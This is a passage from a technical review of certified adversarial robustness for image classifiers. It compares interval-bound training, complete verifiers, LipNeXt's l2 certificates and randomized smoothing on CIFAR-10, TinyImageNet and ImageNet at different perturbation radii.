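The CIFAR-10 results of Gowal and colleagues show how the benefit of a complete solver varies with the radius. They trained one network with IBP for each radius:

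| CIFAR-10 radius | Certified with IBP (%) | Certified with complete solver (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.12 | 50.02 | 54.91 |
| 8/255 | 31.56 | 32.04 | 34.77 |

The solver added 5.90 points at 2/255, closing 55% of the gap between the IBP certificates and the accuracy under attack. At 8/255, the gap was much smaller, and the solver added 0.48 points, closing 15% of it. The test radius only partly explains this difference, because training at 8/255 also forces the network to keep its intervals narrow, so a better verifier can add less.

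The newer losses can be adjusted for this difference through α, the weight on the interval bounds. De Palma and colleagues observed that larger values seem to help at larger radii, where branch and bound is less effective. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, MTL-IBP had its best trade-offs with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at a radius of 2/255, and with α around 0.5 at 8/255.

With that much weight on the bounds, MTL-IBP is close to plain IBP training and loses most of its advantage. In their comparison with published results, MTL-IBP is 7.06 points ahead of the best IBP network at 2/255 (63.24% against 56.18%), although the IBP network is twice as wide. At 8/255, the lead is 0.47 points (35.44% against 34.97%).

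### When tight interval bounds pay off

Mao and colleagues compared the tightness of the interval bounds (1 means exact) at both CIFAR-10 radii on a four-layer network. The certified accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications:

| Method | Tightness, 2/255 | Certified (%), 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Certified (%), 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 26.7 |
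| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

The two methods with the loosest bounds lead at 2/255 and come last at 8/255. COLT beats IBP by 9.4 points at 2/255 but trails it by 4.3 points at 8/255.

In a second experiment, they trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at many radii, from 0.00001 to 0.05, with IBP, SABR and adversarial training. Tightness rose with the radius under IBP and SABR, reaching 0.98, but hardly changed under adversarial training. High tightness lowered certified accuracy at radii of 0.005 and below, but raised it at 0.01 and above.

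In decimals, 1/255 is 0.0039, 2/255 is 0.0078 and 8/255 is 0.031. The TinyImageNet radius of 1/255 is therefore in the range where tight bounds reduced certified accuracy, while 8/255 is well inside the range where they increased it. The crossover depends on the network, the data and the verifier, so it could be different for CNN-7 on TinyImageNet. But the best TinyImageNet settings found so far put very little weight on interval bounds, which fits the CIFAR-10 pattern.

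For example, Mao and colleagues found that SABR's tightness depends mainly on the size of its small box, λε, and much less on ε itself. After De Palma and colleagues retuned SABR for TinyImageNet, the half-width of this box was only one hundredth of an 8-bit step. Training on such a small box does little to tighten the bounds, so the method works only as long as the verifier can make up for their looseness.

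Some of the progress at 1/255 therefore comes from better ways of combining loose bounds with strong verifiers. A method that would do well at 4/255 could look mediocre on the current benchmark, so researchers might drop it.

### Results at larger radii

The standard comparisons contain no certified results for TinyImageNet or 64×64 ImageNet at 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. De Palma and colleagues list results for CIFAR-10 at two radii, but for the two larger datasets only at 1/255. Shi and colleagues tested additional radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but kept TinyImageNet at 1/255. Some researchers, including Kaulen and colleagues, have trained on TinyImageNet with a larger radius to improve the result at 1/255. Someone may have published a certified result at a larger radius, but none has become a standard comparison for new methods.

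The results at 1/255 limit the accuracy that can be certified for the same networks at larger radii, because a network that is robust on an image at one radius is also robust on it at any smaller radius. The CC-IBP networks that De Palma trained in 2026 had 30.00% accuracy under attack at 1/255 on TinyImageNet and 16.75% on 64×64 ImageNet, so no verifier could certify higher accuracies for them at any larger radius. A new network with certified accuracy above 30.67% on TinyImageNet at 2/255 would also set a record at 1/255.

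Certified accuracy at 1/255 gives no useful lower limit on certified accuracy at 2/255. Two networks can have identical results on the current benchmark even if every certified image is robust only up to 1.1/255 for one and up to 4/255 for the other. At 2/255, the first network's certified accuracy would be zero, and the second's would be the same as at 1/255.

Even two measurements are not enough to extrapolate safely to a larger radius. Gowal and colleagues trained an MNIST network for a radius of 0.4 and measured certified accuracy of 95.52% at 0.2 and 91.95% at 0.3. A straight line through these points would give 88.38% at 0.4, but the measured accuracy was 85.12%. None of these radii exceeded the one used in training, and accuracy could fall faster beyond it.

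Training a new network for each radius avoids that problem but costs clean accuracy. With the improved IBP training of Shi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 results changed as follows:

| CIFAR-10 radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 66.84 | 52.85 |
| 8/255 | 48.28 | 34.42 |
| 16/255 | 36.65 | 24.48 |

An estimate for TinyImageNet based on the decline on CIFAR-10 depends on which method's decline is used. Between 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma's CC-IBP networks kept 55% of their certified accuracy, SortNet kept 71% and COLT kept 45%. Applying these shares to CC-IBP's 26.45% on TinyImageNet would give 14.5%, 18.8% and 12.0% at 4/255. The true value may lie outside this range, because the calculation assumes that robustness declines at the same rate with 200 classes as with ten.

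### Hard without being hopeless

The best argument for 1/255 is that a benchmark has to separate good methods from bad ones. If every method's accuracy is close to that of a constant classifier, a better training loss may not visibly improve the results. In 2018, certified accuracy on 64×64 ImageNet was 6.13% at 1/255, so there was little reason to try 8/255. Researchers could make progress at the smaller radius, and certified accuracy there has since more than doubled.

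This defence has become weaker, especially for TinyImageNet. The best certified accuracy there is now about 30%, so accuracy at 2/255 could be half that and still be close to 15.86%, the state of the art in 2020. The best result on 64×64 ImageNet is about 14%, so accuracy has less room to fall at a larger radius, but even a third of that would be far above the 0.1% of a constant classifier.

Computing time is a more serious obstacle, since verification at 1/255 already takes days and would probably take longer at 2/255. A first measurement could be much faster, because De Palma and colleagues have released trained networks, and running CROWN on them at 2/255 would require neither new training nor branch and bound. The result would probably understate what is achievable, because these networks were tuned for 1/255 and for a stronger verifier, but it would give a lower limit, which is not available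 now.

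## What 64×64 images leave out about full-size ImageNet

ImageNet classifiers usually take 224×224 images, which have 150,528 colour values, about 12 times as many as the 12,288 in a 64×64 image. A certificate for the small image can carry over to the original photograph, depending on the filter used to shrink it. But shrinking removes detail that a better classifier could use, and the methods used for the 64×64 results need much more computing resources at full size.

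### Making the small images

*A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced 64×64 ImageNet as a substitute for ImageNet that needs less compute. The dataset keeps all 1,000 classes and every image, but each original is resized to a 64×64 square, which distorts pictures that aren't square. The files take up 16 GB, compared with 145 GB for the originals.

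Resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of original pixels, and the filter determines the weights. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared six filters from Pillow, an image-processing library, by training small networks on the resulting images. The "nearest" filter, which copies one original pixel, gave the worst results. The other five performed about equally well. They used the "box" filter, which takes a plain average over each area, for their remaining experiments. They do not explicitly state which filter produced the released files.

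They also trained larger networks at three image sizes, without any protection against attacks. The table gives the accuracy and number of weights for five of these networks:

| Image size | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 40.06% (8.9 million) | not tested |
| 32×32 | 54.64% (9.5 million) | 59.04% (37.1 million) |
| 64×64 | 60.45% (6.2 million) | 67.66% (37.6 million) |

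At 32×32, the larger network roughly matches the 59.3% accuracy that AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, achieved on full-size images. Enlarging the images to 64×64 adds 8.62 percentage points with almost the same number of weights.

### When a certificate survives shrinking

A classifier can shrink a full-size photograph and then run a certified 64×64 network on the result. The following derivation, which is not from the papers, shows when the certificate for the small image also covers changes to the photograph. It extends the earlier argument about averaging 2×2 blocks to other filters.

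Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the original values that contribute to one new value z, with weights aᵢ that add up to 1:

z = Σ aᵢxᵢ.

If each xᵢ changes by at most ε, then z changes by at most ε · Σ|aᵢ|. When no weight is negative, Σ|aᵢ| is 1, so z also changes by at most ε. Every permitted change to the photograph therefore produces a permitted change to the small image, so the 64×64 certificate holds for the whole classifier at the same radius.

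The argument still holds at ε = 1/255 if the averages are rounded to 8-bit values, provided halves always round up. Two numbers at most one step apart remain at most one step apart after such rounding.

Unlike the box, nearest, bilinear and Hamming filters, the bicubic and Lanczos filters have negative weights, which make the result look sharper by subtracting a little of the surrounding pixels. When a bicubic filter halves an image's width and height, the absolute weights add up to about 1.19 in each direction, or 1.41 for the two together. A one-step change to the photograph could then move a value in the small image by 1.41 steps, outside a certified radius of 1/255. The certificate would still cover changes to the photograph of up to 0.71 steps, but values in an 8-bit photograph can't change by less than one step.

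If the box filter produced the released files, CC-Dist's 14.12% is therefore also a deterministic certified accuracy for full-size ImageNet at 1/255, but only for the combination of shrinking and the 64×64 network. A network that takes all 150,528 values as input can be affected by patterns that shrinking removes. For example, if neighbouring pixels alternately rise and fall by one step, averaging over 2×2 blocks cancels the changes, but the same pattern might change the output of a full-size network.

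### Lost detail is not the main limit yet

Any classifier that shrinks its input loses some accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 91.0% as the best ImageNet accuracy of ordinary networks and 82.6% as the median among published entries. The best 64×64 network in the 2017 experiments is 15 to 23 points below these figures. Part of that gap comes from newer architectures and additional training data, so the loss from lower resolution alone is probably smaller.

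Certified networks are far from this limit. CC-Dist classifies only 28.62% of the unaltered 64×64 images correctly, 39 points below the best ordinary network at the same resolution. Even the smallest 64×64 network that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained, with 0.44 million weights, reached 37.65%. The version of CNN-7 that De Palma and colleagues use has about 17.7 million weights, 40 times as many, based on the layer sizes they list. Most of these are in a single fully connected layer, so the total is a poor guide to how well the network can recognise images.

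Better certified training could therefore improve results at 64×64 considerably before the missing detail became the main obstacle. Moving to 224×224 images without better training might bring little improvement, or none if the larger network were harder to certify.

### CNN-7 at 224×224

With the same layer settings, CNN-7 would have about 10.0 million ReLUs on a 224×224 image, compared with 820,000 on a 64×64 one. Its first fully connected layer would grow from 16.8 million to 205.5 million weights.

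Interval training would still be feasible. Storing a lower and an upper limit for every ReLU takes about 80 MB per image, or 10.3 GB for the batches of 128 images that De Palma and colleagues used. Training needs several times that much memory for gradients and other intermediate values, but smaller batches or multiple cards would help. If training time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, their 98-hour MTL-IBP run would take about 50 days on one card. For comparison, Chrabaszcz and colleagues spent 22 days on one card training their largest 64×64 network in 2017.

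Checking the finished network with interval bounds would also take little compute, about two ordinary passes per image, but the better 64×64 results depend on CROWN and branch and bound. CROWN works backwards from the class scores and keeps a coefficient for every pair of a margin and a neuron in the layer it has reached. With 999 margins and 3.2 million neurons in the first layer, these coefficients would take up 12.8 GB for a single image, compared with about 1 GB at 64×64. Processing a few classes at a time saves memory but takes longer.

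Branch and bound would also take more computation on full-size images. Before splitting, De Palma and colleagues tighten the bounds on every ReLU that could be on or off. If about 1% of the ReLUs are undecided, moving to full-size images raises their number from about 8,200 to 100,000. Each bound also takes about 12 times as much computation, so this step alone would take roughly 150 times as much.

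Verification already takes a lot of compute at 64×64. With a limit of 1,800 seconds for each of the 50,000 validation images, the maximum is 25,000 hours, or almost three years on one machine. In practice it takes much less, because De Palma and colleagues' CC-IBP network classifies only 9,810 of the images correctly, and CROWN or IBP certifies 5,320 of those. Branch and bound has to examine the remaining 4,490, which takes at most 2,245 hours.

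At full size, a time limit would keep the total computation manageable, but more images would reach the limit without a proof. This might have little effect on the final result, since branch and bound supplied only about a tenth of the 64×64 certificates. It is harder to predict whether CROWN's bounds would remain tight enough at 224×224, and the 64×64 experiments do not show this.

The comparison by De Palma and colleagues contains no deterministic ℓ∞ result for a network trained directly on 224×224 images. No such result seems to have become a standard baseline, though one may exist in the wider literature. To be an improvement, it would have to exceed the 14.12% already achievable by shrinking the image first.

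### Full-size networks that have only faced attacks

Accuracy under attack is much higher at full size, even with a larger radius. De Palma and colleagues cite a 2023 network by Singh and colleagues that kept 57.70% accuracy at 4/255. The highest figure in Bunzel's 2026 survey of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, is 62.12%, from the 2024 network MeanSparse Swin-L. The survey's ImageNet entries end in 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere.

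The need for a proof does not fully explain the contrast with CC-Dist's 14.12% at 1/255. Comparing smaller networks helps separate the causes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that a small vision transformer by Singh and colleagues, with 22.8 million weights, kept 49.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 full-size images. De Palma's adversarially trained CNN-7 kept only 25.34% on 64×64 images, at a quarter of the radius.

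Neither the vision transformer nor the CNN-7 teacher had certified training, so the 24-point difference between them must come from architecture, resolution and training method. CC-Dist's certified accuracy is another 11 points below the teacher's accuracy under attack. More than two thirds of the gap between the vision transformer and CC-Dist therefore exists before certification is involved. This estimate is rough because the radii differ and De Palma chose the teacher for its effect on the student.

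Full-size networks also lose less accuracy on unaltered images from adversarial training. Across 30 ImageNet networks, Bunzel finds an average loss of 8.52 points compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture. These networks' accuracy under attack could still fall if the attack were stronger. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* includes a Wide-ResNet that kept 48.4% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD but only 42.4% under AutoAttack. Another network fell less, from 46.0% to 43.1%, and so ranked slightly above the Wide-ResNet under AutoAttack.

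### LipNeXt: certificates for Euclidean distance

Other methods can certify full-size ImageNet classifiers, mostly for ℓ2 changes. One approach applies SortNet's principle to Euclidean distance by making the network 1-Lipschitz for ℓ2, which means the vector of class scores moves no further than the input. The lead of one score over another can shrink by at most √2 times the length of the change. If the top score leads the second-highest by 0.4, for example, the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same for every change shorter than 0.283, or about 72/255.

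Multiplying the bounds of a deep network's layers gives a simple bound for the whole network, but it can be much too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can double a distance, so the product is 4, although the two layers together leave every input unchanged. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve all distances, so the bound for any number of them is 1.

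*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this property to train networks with up to two billion weights. Earlier methods rebuilt each orthogonal matrix from unrestricted weights at every step, which took a lot of computation. LipNeXt instead multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation, which it approximates with a few matrix multiplications. Once per epoch, it corrects the accumulated error by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

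The network also needs to combine information from neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the channel and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces ordinary convolutions with a step that shifts some channels by one position in each direction and combines them with orthogonal matrices.

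These are the largest LipNeXt networks' results, with a separate ImageNet network for each radius:

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 36/255 | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 72/255 | 45.5 | 25.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 108/255 | 45.5 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At radius 1, LipNeXt's ImageNet result is 8.2 points above that of the earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison. At 36/255, it is only 0.5 points above that of the best earlier network, which trained on additional generated images. LipNeXt did not use such images on ImageNet.

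LipNeXt improves with size, whereas CNN-7 and SortNet have not in the limited range of sizes tested so far. On 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and the gain levelled off after 64 layers. Certification doesn't require a branch-and-bound search, so the computation that search needs does not limit the size of the network.

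### Why ℓ2 and ℓ∞ figures cannot be ranked

LipNeXt's 35.0% on TinyImageNet can't be compared directly with the 30.67% that Kaulen and colleagues reached with MTL-IBP, because the two certificates cover different changes to the image. LipNeXt's ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 steps if all the others stay the same, whereas MTL-IBP's ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 allows each value to change by only one step.

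Conversely, ℓ∞ allows all 12,288 values to change by one step at once. Changing k values by one step has a Euclidean length of √k/255, so LipNeXt's three radii cover such changes to at most 1,296, 5,184 and 11,664 values. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other at any of these radii. A network could be robust to one set and not to the other, so the percentages alone don't show which method is better.

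An ℓ2 certificate covers the whole ℓ∞ region if its radius is at least the ε√d calculated earlier, which is about 111/255 at 64×64, just beyond the largest radius in the table. If LipNeXt's certified accuracy kept falling at the rate it does between 72/255 and 108/255, it would be about 17% at that radius. This would also be a valid ℓ∞ certified accuracy at 1/255, well below MTL-IBP's 30.67%. But it would probably understate LipNeXt's ℓ∞ robustness, because the ℓ2 certificate has to cover many changes that ℓ∞ does not allow.

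### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives much higher certified accuracies on ImageNet, with a different kind of guarantee. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and predicts the class with the most votes. If a noisy copy gets the right answer with probability at least p, and p is above one half, the vote is robust within an ℓ2 radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

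where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula is exact, but the program has to estimate p from a finite number of copies. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, with a small chance that the estimate of p, and hence the radius, is too high.

More noise allows larger radii. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 2 requires p to be at least 99.997%. Establishing this with 99.9% confidence takes about 218,000 noisy copies, all classified correctly. With σ = 1, p only needs to be 97.7%, which takes about 300 copies to establish in the same way. But stronger noise makes the image harder to recognise, so some recent methods clean each copy before classification with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise.

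*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares published ImageNet results. DensePure, which uses a diffusion model, has 67.0% certified accuracy at radius 1 and 42.2% at radius 2. An earlier diffusion method has 54.3% and 29.5%. The paper's own method reaches 45.7% at radius 1, but it relies on an estimate of how much a change in the input can change the network's output. If that estimate is too low, the stated radius is too large, so the 45.7% is not a guarantee in the same sense as the diffusion results.

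The smoothing results at radius 2 can also be converted to ℓ∞ results if the published radii use the usual scale from 0 to 1. Changing every value of an image by 1/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.52 at 224×224 and 1.74 at 256×256, both within radius 2. On that scale, DensePure's 42.2% is therefore also a probabilistic certified accuracy for ℓ∞ at 1/255, about three times CC-Dist's 14.12%. LipNeXt's deterministic certificates can't be converted this way because their radius is only 1.

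The higher accuracy takes a lot of computation. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 36.47 minutes per image for DensePure, 25.6 for the earlier diffusion method and about 3 for ordinary randomized smoothing. At DensePure's speed, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take about 30,400 hours, more than the 25,000-hour maximum for branch and bound on the 64×64 images. Unlike a network with a deterministic certificate, a smoothed classifier must also classify many noisy copies of each new image, because its guarantee applies to the vote over those copies.
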